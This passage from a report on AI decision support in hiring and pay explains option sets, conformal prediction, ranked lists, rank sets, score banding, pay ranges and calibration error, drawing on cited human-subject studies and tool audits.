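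Altinger and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have mentally sorted the options into anti-inflammatories and everything else, rather than comparing the drugs with one another. If so, a second drug strengthened the hint about which kind of treatment to choose. An HR screen that lists three external candidates beside one internal candidate could give a similar hint without anyone intending it.

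### The break-even rule

Comparing helps only if people are good at it. Suppose the software's top answer is right 70% of the time, and its best three answers include the right one 92% of the time. A decision-maker who always accepts the top answer is right in 70% of cases. One who chooses among the three can be right in at most 92%, and gets there only if she always recognises the right answer when she sees it. If she recognises it with probability *p*, her accuracy is 0.92 × *p*, so options win when

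*p* > 0.70 / 0.92 = 0.76.

She has to pick correctly from the three more than 76% of the time. Picking at random would give her about 31% accuracy overall.

Choosing correctly from several recommendations can be demanding. In one task in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people recruited online read Reddit comments and chose the emotion each one expressed from a list of ten. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, and its top three included the right answer 94.4% of the time. To break even with the top answer alone, people shown the top three had to choose the right answer 71% of the time when it was included. They got 55.4% right overall, so they chose it at most 59% of the time when it was included. They would have scored almost 12 points higher by accepting the top answer without reading the comments.

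The same experiment had two other tasks. In one, people classified what a name in a sentence referred to, such as a company or a politician, and the model's top answer again did better than people who had three options. In the other, people identified objects photographed from odd angles. Those given options did better than the model's top answer, but so did those with no help. Option sets seem to work best when the decision-maker is already good at the task, so an employer should check this before choosing how to display recommendations.

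People sometimes override a single recommendation, but the rule assumes they always accept it. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters using 85% accurate software overrode so much good advice that they were about 11 percentage points less accurate than the software. If recruiters using the 70% software also fell 11 points below it, the single-answer screen would produce 59% accuracy, and the option set would need a pick rate of only 64% to match it.

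Overriding can also raise accuracy. For the photographs that Zhang and colleagues used, the model's top answer was right about 58% of the time, and its top ten included the right label about 77% of the time. People who saw only the top answer got 63% right, because they rejected some of its mistakes. People who saw ten answers got 64%, and people with no help got 41%. Showing ten answers instead of one therefore made almost no difference, although both groups did better than they would have by always accepting the top answer. A more recent experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), compared one predicted answer with the same answer plus probabilities for every alternative, but with 20 people in each group it could have detected only large effects.

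The same calculation applies to each added option. Suppose two options include the right answer 85% of the time, and when they do, a manager picks it 80% of the time, for an accuracy of 68%. A third option that raises the 85% to 92% is worth adding only if she still picks the right answer at least 74% of the time when it is included. Her rate will probably decline somewhat. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), a study with 2,751 participants, found that people labelling images did better with smaller sets, as long as the set included the right answer and the image wasn't too easy. How many options are too many depends on how similar they are and how well people know the subject.

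### Sets that grow with uncertainty

A fixed shortlist of three is too long when the software rates one option well above the rest, and may be too short when it doesn't. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, varies the length of the list while controlling how often it includes the right answer. The method needs a task with one right answer for each case, so job grading illustrates it better than hiring does. Suppose an employer's software assigns each new job to one of eight pay grades, and a committee's ruling counts as the correct grade.

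The employer first sets aside a calibration sample, here 99 past jobs that the committee has graded and that were not used to train the model. Each job's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct grade. A job scores 0.30 if that probability was 70% and 0.90 if it was only 10%, so a higher score means the model did worse.

Next, the employer chooses an acceptable error rate, say 10%, and sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, rounded up if the result isn't a whole number. If the 90th score is 0.85, the software shows, for every new job, each grade that would score 0.85 or less. These are the grades to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

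| New job | Model's probabilities | Grades shown |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | Grade 3: 93%; all others 7% | 3 |
| Data analyst | Grade 5: 55%; grade 6: 25%; grade 4: 12%; all others 8% | 5, 6 |
| Sustainability lead | Grade 6: 30%; grade 7: 27%; grade 5: 21%; grade 8: 17%; all others 5% | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The resulting coverage guarantee is that the sets will include the correct grade at least 90% of the time on average. This holds if the new job comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, because its score is then equally likely to land in any of 100 positions, 90 of which are at or below the cut-off. The model's percentages don't have to be accurate, but a poor model produces longer sets.

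The 90% guarantee describes the long run of cases, so it does not mean that the data analyst's job has a 90% chance of belonging in grade 5 or 6. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes make this mistake when they describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 99 jobs in the sample, one employer's sets might cover 87% of new jobs and another's 93%. The guarantee no longer applies if the company starts creating new kinds of jobs.

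The guarantee also does not apply within each group. Suppose 80% of new jobs are in offices and 20% in warehouses. Sets that include the right grade for 94% of office jobs and 74% of warehouse jobs meet the 90% target exactly. An employer can calibrate separately for each group, but that takes more data and can make decisions more unequal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with human participants that sets with equal coverage across groups led to more unequal decisions than ordinary conformal sets did. Making the sets equally long for each group reduced the inequality. A likely reason is that equal coverage requires longer sets for the group on which the model does worse, and people find longer sets harder to use.

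A conformal set also doesn't indicate which of its members is most likely. Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way to choose from the set for a decision-maker who wants to be right as often as possible. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a bad outcome can sensibly choose the answer whose worst possible error is smallest. If the set consists of grades 5, 6 and 7 and contains the right answer, grade 6 can be wrong by at most one grade, while 5 and 7 can be wrong by two.

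How much a set of recommendations helps depends on its user. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulated an expert who always recognises the right answer if the set includes it, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. The expert's accuracy equals the coverage, which is how often the set includes the right answer, so she benefits from longer sets. The guesser needs short sets, and real managers are somewhere between the two.

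In an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists in all three of the tasks described above. The researchers assigned each of 450 people to one task, with no help, a fixed list of three answers or a conformal set. They told those who got suggestions how often the suggestions included the right answer. The conformal sets included it about as often as the fixed lists did but were shorter on average. For the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists, but the model's top answer alone would have been right 67.2% of the time.

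The biggest gains came on cases where the conformal set contained only one answer. So this experiment is partly evidence for showing one option when the model is confident, even though it appears to favour showing several. It had no group that always saw a single answer, though that comparison would have been more useful to a designer choosing between one and several.

Zhang and colleagues did have such a group, and the results depended heavily on how difficult the photograph was. Overall, people with conformal sets got 66% right and people with one answer got 63%. The researchers had distorted most of the photographs with effects such as blur or frost, but had not distorted those used for calibration. On distorted photographs that were still easy for the model, people with conformal sets got about 80% right and people with one answer about 90%. On a group of hard ones, for which the model's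 top answer was always wrong, people got 45% right with sets, 17% with one answer and 24% with no help. On the hard photographs with the longest sets, which averaged 91 labels, people with sets did no better than people with no help.

People often missed the right label even when it was on the screen. The sets included it for about 95% of the photographs used, but people got only 66% right. A high coverage figure in a vendor's brochure therefore does not predict how well managers will decide.

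### Blocking the other options

If people choose badly when they leave a good set, one remedy is to require them to choose from it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this by asking people to identify images in 16 categories. Some participants had to choose from a conformal set, while others could also click "Other" and choose any category. Those restricted to the set were more accurate across the whole range of useful coverage levels. People alone got 76.0% right and the model alone 84.8%, which would help explain why letting people leave the set reduced accuracy. The result could reverse with experienced recruiters and a weaker model.

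Blocking choices outside the set can do harm that average accuracy doesn't show. When the set omits the right answer, nobody can choose it, including people who would have found it unaided. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm and show how a designer can cap its frequency. Using decisions from two human studies, they found that reducing the harm also reduced accuracy. In hiring, the person harmed is an applicant the recruiter would have chosen if the screen had not excluded them.

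Adding more decision-makers doesn't remove this problem. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the method to several experts who must each choose from a set. If an interview panel worked this way from one shared set, an omission would mislead every panellist. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) instead proposes that the person first name a set of possible answers, which the AI then combines with its own information. A recruiter could then put her own candidates on the list before the software narrows it.

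Blocking also affects how people feel about their work. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, analysed results from 274 people recruited online who supervised simulated delivery drones. Each watched ten 40-second videos in which a drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds after a warning sound, six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose. Participants could select one, two, four or all six actions, depending on their group. The software greyed out the others as not recommended.

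Participants with one selectable action were faster and more accurate than every other group. They also found the work less demanding than people with four or six actions did. But they felt less autonomous than all the other groups, and they found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. The gap in autonomy grew with practice, from 0.2–0.5 points on a seven-point scale after the first drone to 0.7–1.0 points after the fifth. Motivation did not differ between the groups, though ten short videos may be too few to reduce it.

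The accuracy result is almost no evidence about single recommendations in general, because the correct action was selectable in every round that counted. (The researchers excluded the tenth round, in which no action could save the drone.) People with one action could fail only by not clicking in time. Under the break-even rule, no option set could have beaten a top answer that was right 100% of the time. If the software had been right 70% of the time, people with one selectable action could have saved at most 70% of the drones.

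Comparing two, four and six actions is more informative. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between these groups. This may be because the wrong actions they left selectable were the ones people in an earlier study had picked most often, so even the group with two actions faced the most tempting mistake. A separate analysis over time estimated that people with six actions started about 15 points behind those with two and had almost caught up by the ninth round.

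Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more correct decisions. Autonomy may have improved their accuracy, but success may instead have made them feel more in control, because they learned after each round whether they had saved the drone.

Two selectable actions were enough to restore most of the feeling of autonomy. Faas and colleagues warn that pseudo-choices could therefore keep people satisfied. A vendor could add an obviously weak second candidate to every recommendation, and managers might feel that they were deciding while the software still determined the outcome. A later section covers whether people feel free to override a recommendation.

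### When several candidates are suitable

The break-even rule and conformal prediction both assume that each case has exactly one right answer. Job grading can meet that condition because a committee rules on each job. Hiring decisions usually don't have a single right answer, so a shortlist of A, B and C is ambiguous.

A recommendation of three candidates could mean that one is the best choice but the software can't identify which, so the manager should gather more evidence, perhaps by setting a work test. It could also mean that all three would do the job well. Further testing would then waste everyone's time, and the manager could reasonably choose by start date or by drawing lots. Or candidate A may be the strongest seller and candidate B the best with colleagues. No test will settle that choice, because the manager has to decide what the job needs most. A designer who knows which meaning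 applies can state it on the screen in a sentence.

Coverage also needs a new definition. Suppose 20 people apply and six are suitable. A promise that the shortlist contains at least one suitable person protects an employer with one vacancy, but a list with one good candidate and two poor ones satisfies it. A promise that everyone on the list is suitable protects against a bad hire, but a list of three would leave out three other suitable people. A promise to include every suitable applicant is the fairest to applicants, but it requires a list of at least six, probably more. To check any of these promises, the employer needs to know which past applicants were suitable, and it has little evidence about those it rejected.

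Each drone emergency that counted towards accuracy had one correct action, while the physicians' alternatives were all acceptable. The physician trial is closer to the situation of a manager choosing among several good candidates. It suggests that the number of candidates recommended to her can affect whether she departs from her original plan without making her decision more or less correct.

An unordered set of suitable candidates also leaves the decision-maker to choose among them by her own preferences. The professionals in Germany and Italy, for instance, tended to favour women when they had no software. An employer that replaces one name with three may therefore replace a bias in the software's choice with one in the manager's, so it should compare who gets chosen when managers see one name and when they see three.

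## Ranked lists, scores and bands

A ranked list can include every applicant, unlike a shortlist of three. But people focus most on the names near the top, and the order of those names often depends on score differences too small to be meaningful. Designers can show how uncertain each rank is or treat close scores as ties.

### Who gets a closer look

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, recorded what 93 people clicked while using a ranked list to choose applicants. Nine in ten were students, mostly of psychology. In each of two tasks, participants had up to ten minutes to pick and rank the best five of ten applicants, first for a head of marketing and then for the manager of a psychosocial facility.

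The opening screen ranked all ten applicants by fit and showed a few keywords from each CV. Clicking on an applicant opened a profile covering education, abilities and personality, and a further click opened the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. The dashboard was a mock-up, but participants believed an AI had produced the assessments. In each task the researchers had deliberately ranked two applicants too high and one too low. Participants could not detect these errors from the opening screen alone.

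In the first task, 36 participants viewed the top-ranked applicant's details more often than any other applicant's, and 20 did so in the second. If participants had spread their attention evenly, the figure would have been about nine. The applicants ranked eighth to tenth again got less attention than those in the middle.

Malin and colleagues attribute this to status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an option that someone else has already selected. Some of it was also sensible, because seven of the ten applicants were in the right place and the task was to find the best five. Every participant saw a ranked list, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the AI's ranking from the habit of starting at the top of any list. The researchers suggest showing applicants unranked or in random order, but they didn't test this.

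In 31 of the 186 decision paths (two per participant), people chose without opening a single profile. Thirteen participants did this in both tasks and five in the first task only. All of these selections contained errors, but participants could not have found the planted mistakes from the opening screen alone. It is more worrying that people looked only at the summary in one case out of six, even though they had ten applicants, ten minutes and no other work to do.

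In the other 155 decision paths, people who viewed the applicants more evenly made better selections, partly because they opened more profile pages. Reading the chatbot conversations made no detectable difference. The researchers did not assign viewing styles, so careful people may have both viewed applicants more evenly and chosen better.

About a third of the participants read beforehand that they were responsible for their decision under EU data protection law and would have to justify it afterwards, while another group read a warning about system errors. The responsibility reminder had no detectable effect on how many pages people opened or how well they chose. Its estimated effect on selection quality was a loss of about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. That estimate excludes the 31 paths with no profile views, so it can't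 be used to tell whether the reminder led more people to open a profile.

### What happens when the order changes

*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) isolated the effect of position by keeping the applicants the same and changing only their order. The 1,079 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, chose four of ten workers for each of three jobs: shopping, staffing an event and helping someone move house. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring freelancers. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the bottom half. The study compared TaskRabbit's own order, a random order and an order adjusted to place women higher.

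Moving women up the list generally led participants to choose more of them. The effect was weaker for jobs in which participants had a persistent gender preference, and stronger when the women's profiles resembled the men's. Some participants overrode the ranking and deliberately picked from the bottom to "give inexperienced candidates a chance".

TaskRabbit's scores also show that people next to each other on a ranked list can have nearly equal scores. In one set, the woman in fourth place had a relevance score of 0.8485 and the man in fifth had 0.8481, and first and tenth place differed by only 0.035. Ranks from 1 to 10 look evenly spaced regardless of the gaps between the scores.

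Ranking can still be useful. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that suggests the order in which academic hiring committees should read CVs and leaves every decision to them. They tested it on 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant to the job. To reach 95% of the relevant CVs, someone would need to read 49% of the pile in the tool's order, compared with 95% in an arbitrary order. No human readers took part in the test, and the benefit depends on a committee reading enough of the pile carefully, which Malin and colleagues' participants often didn't manage with ten applicants.

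### False precision

False precision means showing a number in more detail than the underlying measurement supports. Showing a score as 7.23 out of 10 implies that the difference between 7.23 and 7.13 is meaningful, but a recruiter cannot tell from the screen whether it is.

For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two hiring platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. It set up ten identical adverts for each job and sent the same CV to all ten. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 for a legal officer's CV and from 1.9 to 3.3 for a technologist's. It also scored the same scripted interview answers from 4.9 to 6.0. Manatal was steadier, giving eight of the ten technologist applications 28%, but it scored one ChatGPT-written CV at 55% on one submission and 78% on another.

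An employer using Talenteria with a pass mark of 6 would have rejected two copies of the legal officer's CV and accepted the rest. These were small tests on free trial accounts, so they are weak evidence of how much scores usually vary. Talenteria told Privacy International that it had since updated its AI models and scoring, while Manatal did not respond.

Newer models still have the problem. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four models score 572 CVs for 11 jobs, and repeated this seven times without changing anything. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, are general-purpose language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. All four rated each CV on the same seven criteria, and a formula combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The last column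 of the table comes from a separate set of 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions, labelled for whether they matched.

| Model | Typical variation in one CV's score (standard deviation) | Top-five places that changed between runs | Chance that a suitable CV outscores an unsuitable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 30% | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 18% | 64% |
| JEV | 0.5 points | 3% | 63% |
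| Laya | 0 points | 0% | 52% |

With GPT-6 Luna, whether an applicant made the top five could depend on which run the recruiter saw. Some of this variation came from ties at the cut-off, because the language models used coarser scales.

Laya gave a CV the same score each time it was submitted, but it was barely better than chance at recognising suitable CVs. An employer that tests a product by submitting the same CV twice would rate Laya the best of the four. Adding one irrelevant line to a shortlisted CV, such as a name or a gender, pushed it out of Laya's top five in 12% to 24% of cases.

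Rounding the scores makes them look less precise but does not make them more accurate. It can also exaggerate small differences, since 6.4 becomes 6 and 6.6 becomes 7.

### Rank sets

Another approach is to show the uncertainty in the ranks themselves. Researchers at IBM, the hiring-software company Workable and Lancaster University replace each candidate's single rank with a rank set, which lists the ranks the candidate might take and the probability of each (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025, *Humble AI in the real-world*).

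The method works without access to the model's internals. The software makes many copies of each candidate's profile, hides randomly chosen parts of each copy, and has the model score them all, which gives each candidate a spread of scores. The software then draws one of these scores at random for each candidate, ranks the candidates by the drawn scores, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which candidate *i* takes rank *j* is the probability *p*ᵢⱼ.

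Two summaries follow from these probabilities:

Expected rank of candidate *i* = Σⱼ *j* × *p*ᵢⱼ

Entropy of candidate *i* = −Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log *p*ᵢⱼ

Expected rank is the candidate's average position. Entropy measures how widely the candidate's possible ranks are spread. Entropy is zero for someone who always takes the same rank and highest for someone equally likely to take any of them. With five candidates and natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.61. The five applicants from the earlier example might look like this.

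| Applicant | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Expected rank | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| B | 30% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 2.15 | 1.31 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 35% | 15% | 5% | 2.60 | 1.47 |
| D | 5% | 10% | 15% | 50% | 20% | 3.70 | 1.33 |
| E | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 75% | 4.70 | 0.69 |

A comes first in fewer than half of the draws, though an ordinary list would put it first without qualification. Under the model, E's place near the bottom is much more certain.

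Nair and colleagues applied the method to 16 real job adverts, assuming 1,000 candidates for each and a recruiter who sees the top 50. They compared the usual top 50 with the top 50 by expected rank, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Similarity ranged from 0.000 for a business development job, where the lists shared no names, to 0.695 for a warehouse job, where they shared 41. The lists for a typical job shared 12 to 14 names.

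That is strong evidence that the usual shortlist depends on details of the method, but it doesn't establish which list is better. Hiding parts of a profile creates an artificial kind of uncertainty. It penalises a candidate whose case rests on one excellent qualification, because some copies will omit it, and favours one who mentions the same skill in four places. The researchers also ran a simulation with a known correct ranking, and averaging many noisy scores recovered that ranking better than a single noisy score did. This is expected when errors are random, because they cancel out. Averaging doesn't correct an error that recurs in every draw, such as a model undervaluing unusual careers.

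Their prototype let recruiters switch to a table sorted by expected rank, with a second table for high-entropy candidates, those the model was least certain about, who might need a manual review. The researchers showed it to 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policymakers in a half-day workshop. One participant warned that recruiters might read the model's uncertainty as a fault in the candidate. A person in a separate table headed "uncertain" could look like a risky hire, when the model may have been trained on few similar CVs. Nair and colleagues suggest mixing both groups into one list. Another option is to label the missing evidence, for example "The software could not assess this applicant's overseas qualification", so the recruiter knows what to check.

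### Score bands

Personnel psychologists worked on the same problem long before AI, using hiring tests. A band is a range of scores treated as equal because the differences within it could be measurement error. The standard method comes from a 1991 proposal by Cascio, Outtz, Zedeck and Goldstein, which Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, describe in detail. The width of the band is

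*C* × *s* × √(1 − *r*) × √2,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, *r* is the test's reliability (its consistency, from 0 to 1) and *C* sets the level of confidence, with 1.96 for 95%.

Suppose the fit scores in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error of measurement, which is how much a score typically differs from the person's true score, is 10 × √0.10 = 3.16. Both scores in a comparison have this error, so the standard error of the difference is 3.16 × √2 = 4.47. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a band of 8.8 points.

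The band runs from the top score of 84 down to 75.2, so applicants A (84), B (82) and C (80) are tied, while D (74) and E (69) fall outside. If the reliability were 0.70, the band would be 15.2 points wide and all five would be tied. Murphy (1994), in *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability*, warned that with moderate or low reliability, bands are likely to be wider than the test's standard deviation and to include much of the applicant pool. A 95% band is wider than the standard deviation whenever reliability is below 0.87.

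The case for banding rested on adverse impact as well as measurement error. Adverse impact means that a selection method passes a smaller share of one group than of another. Tests of mental ability predict job performance, but hiring strictly from the top score down tends to exclude members of some minority groups. If applicants in the same band are treated as tied, the employer can choose among them on other grounds, including diversity. According to *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline on the debate, US employers dealt with adverse impact by comparing applicants only with others from their own group until the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed this.

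### The dispute over banding

The psychologist Frank Schmidt argued in 1991 that all banding procedures are "fatally flawed logically" because a band ignores large differences inside it but gives weight to tiny differences at its edge. In the example, someone with 75.3 would be tied with A, who scored almost nine points more, while someone with 75.1 would be out. D is six points behind C, within the 8.8 points that are supposed to count as a tie, yet C is in the band and D isn't. D and E are also within 8.8 points of each other, so applying the rule to every neighbouring pair would put all five applicants in one band.

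Murphy and Myors (1995), in *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding*, accept that banding is inconsistent but argue that this doesn't invalidate it, because many other common ways of measuring people and making decisions have the same inconsistency. A student who gets a B with 89 while another gets an A with 90 is in the same position as D. A recruiter who interviews the top three candidates also ignores the differences among them and gives full weight to the gap between third and fourth. These parallels rebut the charge that banding is uniquely illogical, but they don't establish that it is a good idea.

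A sliding band reduces the problem at the edge. Once the employer hires A, the band restarts at B's 82 and extends down to 73.2, which brings in D. *Modeling the effects of banding in personnel selection* (Murphy, Osten and Myors, 1995) simulated fixed and sliding bands alongside seven other features of the hiring system and applicant pool, such as whether the employer picks from the band at random or by score. Complicated interactions among these features had virtually no effect on the shares hired from higher- and lower-scoring groups.

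Critics' second objection, which is harder to answer, is that failing to prove a difference does not prove equality. If true scores and errors both follow a bell curve, A has roughly a two-in-three chance of having a higher true score than B. That chance rises to about 95% against an applicant who scored 76 and is also in the band. An employer that chooses between them by lot ignores this information.

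Employers lose little by ignoring small differences in scores when a test has low validity, meaning that scores correlate weakly with job performance. Those differences then predict little difference in performance. Siskin, cited by Aguinis and colleagues, calculated the gap in expected performance between the top and bottom scorers in a band. The gap was 0.59 standard deviations with a validity of 0.70 and 0.25 with a validity of 0.30.

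The two sides eventually set out their views together in Campion, Outtz and colleagues (2001), *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection*. According to the course outline, Zedeck and Outtz still considered banding a useful way to reduce adverse impact with little loss, and Schmidt still thought it violated its own logic. Murphy, who had defended banding against the logical objection, now called it suboptimal and thought employers would probably do better to make diversity an explicit criterion. An explicit criterion would make clear what the employer is doing. The outline also notes that US courts had upheld banding as long as employers did not systematically prefer minority applicants within a band, but that without such preferences banding did little to reduce adverse impact.

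### Does the band say anything about the job?

The standard band is used to judge whether two people differ on what the test measures, but employers want to know whether they will perform differently at work. Aguinis and colleagues therefore proposed starting from job performance. They use the same formula to calculate a band for performance ratings, place it at the highest performance the test can predict, and then find the test scores that predict the top and bottom of that band.

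Their example is a structured interview scored up to 5. The standard method, at a lower confidence level (*C* = 1), treated scores of 4.71 or more as tied, which covered about 3% of applicants. The new method treated scores of 4.19 or more as tied, which covered about 17%. The interview scores were fairly reliable but predicted performance only moderately well, so many of the differences among high scorers did not clearly reflect differences in job performance.

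Hanges, Grojean and Smith (2000), in *Bounding the concept of test banding*, defended the standard banding method. In reply, Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (2000) recommended their own method for employers that have evidence of how well a test predicts performance, and the standard method for those that don't. A weakness of their method is that unreliable performance ratings widen the band, so a company that rates its staff carelessly will treat more applicants as equal.

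This dispute matters more for AI scores than for traditional tests, because repeating a model run is an easy but misleading way to estimate reliability. For the four models Ul Haq and colleagues tested, the variation between runs would imply 95% bands of about 11 points for GPT-6 Luna, 4 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.4 for JEV and zero for Laya. Laya's scores are the least meaningful, but they would get the narrowest band, and a recruiter would treat a one-point difference as real. A band based on job performance would instead treat nearly everyone Laya scored as tied. An employer without performance data can at least test how scores change when it rewords a CV, reorders its sections or adds an irrelevant line.

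Some tools sort applicants into high, medium and low priority by cutting a probability at fixed points. These groups aren't bands in this sense, because they change with the model's confidence. Mohammadi and colleagues found this in the four-level scale their tool used to check its agreement with a reviewer. After learning from 24 labelled CVs, the tool put 96% of CVs in the two middle levels. After 120, it put 60% in the top and bottom levels, although its ranking of the CVs had hardly changed. A recruiter who saw an applicant move from "medium" to "high" on such a scale would naturally assume that the software had found something new about them.

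If the software always lists tied applicants alphabetically, the same people will benefit from the top position, so it is better to shuffle the order for each viewer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, proposes that software should recommend someone only when the evidence is sufficient and the candidates are clearly separated. Otherwise it should ask for a missing fact, show a tie or leave the decision open. For A, B and C, the missing fact might be whether each has managed a budget, which could distinguish them better than a more precise score.

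### Pay: one figure or a range

Pay recommendations raise the same problems. Suppose software recommends a 4% raise for someone who earns $60,000, and its past recommendations have typically differed from the pay committee's decisions by half a percentage point (one standard deviation). A 95% range is then about 3% to 5%, or $1,800 to $3,000. The difference between 4% and 4.13% is only $78, so a screen that showed "4.13%" would be more precise than an uncertainty of $600 in either direction justifies.

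This range describes the software's uncertainty. HR departments also have "pay bands", the lowest and highest salaries allowed for a grade, and salary surveys report the ranges other employers pay. A manager who sees "3% to 5%" without a label could take it for any of these. If she thinks it is company policy, she will treat 5.5% as forbidden, when it is only unlikely by the software's estimate.

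Both a single figure and a range can cause anchoring, where people shift their own estimate towards a number they have seen. Privacy International raised this concern about hiring scores, suggesting that a recruiter who takes over a candidate with a low score may judge that person more harshly. A single pay figure is an obvious anchor. For example, a manager who would have given a 5.5% raise might see a recommended 4% and settle on 4.5%.

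A range offers several possible anchors. If the recommended raise is 3–5%, a manager with a tight budget may start from 3%, one who fears losing the employee may start from 5%, and one with no strong view may take the midpoint. Widening the range to 2–6% leaves the midpoint at 4% but makes a 2% raise look acceptable, so a designer shouldn't widen a range merely to appear cautious.

Ranges also allow unequal treatment. For example, a manager might give a 5% raise every year to an employee who bargains hard and 3% to one with an identical record who doesn't. Both raises are always within the recommended range. If both employees start at $60,000, the first earns about $97,700 after ten years and the second about $80,600. With a single recommended figure of 4%, both might have earned about $88,800. The single figure would have hidden the software's uncertainty, but it would have made the unequal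 treatment easier to spot, because one employee's raises would have been above the recommendation every year and the other's below it.

An employer can measure anchoring before choosing a display. It could give managers the same fictional employee files and randomly show some managers a recommended raise of 3% and others 5%. If the first group awards 3.3% on average and the second 4.5%, the 2-point difference in recommendations has produced a 1.2-point difference in raises, an anchoring effect of 1.2 / 2 = 60%. A third group could see "3% to 5%". Comparing its average with the others would show which part of the range managers start from, and comparing the spread of raises would indicate how much more an employee's raise depends on their manager when managers see a range instead of a single figure.

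## What a displayed confidence level means

A manager who sees "3% to 5%" has to know what the range describes before she can use it. The same is true of a percentage beside a candidate's name, which could represent at least four different quantities.

### Four numbers that look alike

For applicant A, the four numbers might be as follows.

| Number | Applicant A | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
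| Fit score | 84 out of 100 | How closely A's application matches the job |
| Predicted chance of success | 65% | How likely A is to do well if hired |
| Displayed confidence | 30% | How likely A is to be the best of the five applicants |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | How often the tool's past recommendations were right |

The 30% confidence level is reasonable, even though it looks alarming. A random pick from the five would be right 20% of the time, and B and C are almost as strong as A.

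A recruiter who sees only "A: 84" could take it for any of the four. If she reads it as a chance of success, she will expect about one in six people with that score to disappoint, though the actual rate is closer to one in three. If she reads it as confidence, she will think the software has nearly ruled out B and C. If she reads it as accuracy, she will trust every recommendation equally. But a tool that is right 75% of the time overall might be right in 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and the overall figure doesn't show which kind of case A is.

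Most numbers on hiring screens are fit scores. ADP, a payroll and HR company, explains in *Profile Relevance FAQ's* (2026) that its tool measures how close an applicant's experience, past roles and skills are to the job description, then combines the three results into a rating from "excellent match" to "low match". This rating measures the similarity between two documents. Eightfold (2025), which sells hiring software, describes its score of 0 to 5 as a "predicted degree of match" between a candidate and a job. In January 2026 two job seekers, Kistler and Bhaumik, sued the company, alleging in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that the score ranks applicants by their supposed "likelihood of success". Eightfold disputes the lawsuit's claims (Kulp, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, 2026). Since the two sides describe the same score so differently,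 a busy recruiter could easily confuse degree of match with likelihood of success too.

The same fit score can mean different things from different models. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four language models score 210 résumés from 0 to 100 and decide whether to shortlist each one. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across the models. One model would therefore probably shortlist a résumé it scored 60, while another would probably reject a résumé it gave the same score. One model's average score for a software engineer fell from 72 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model shortlisted both versions every time.

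To turn a fit score into a chance of success, someone has to compare past scores with outcomes. If the employer has hired 40 people who scored about 84, and 26 of them did well, the score corresponds to a 65% chance. Someone also has to define success. The model in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. A recruiter might mistake that for a prediction of how well the applicant would do the job.

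### Calibration and expected calibration error

The usual measure of how far a system's stated confidence departs from its actual accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, an analyst groups recommendations by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

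where *n*ₘ is the number of recommendations in group *m* and *n* is the total.

Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |

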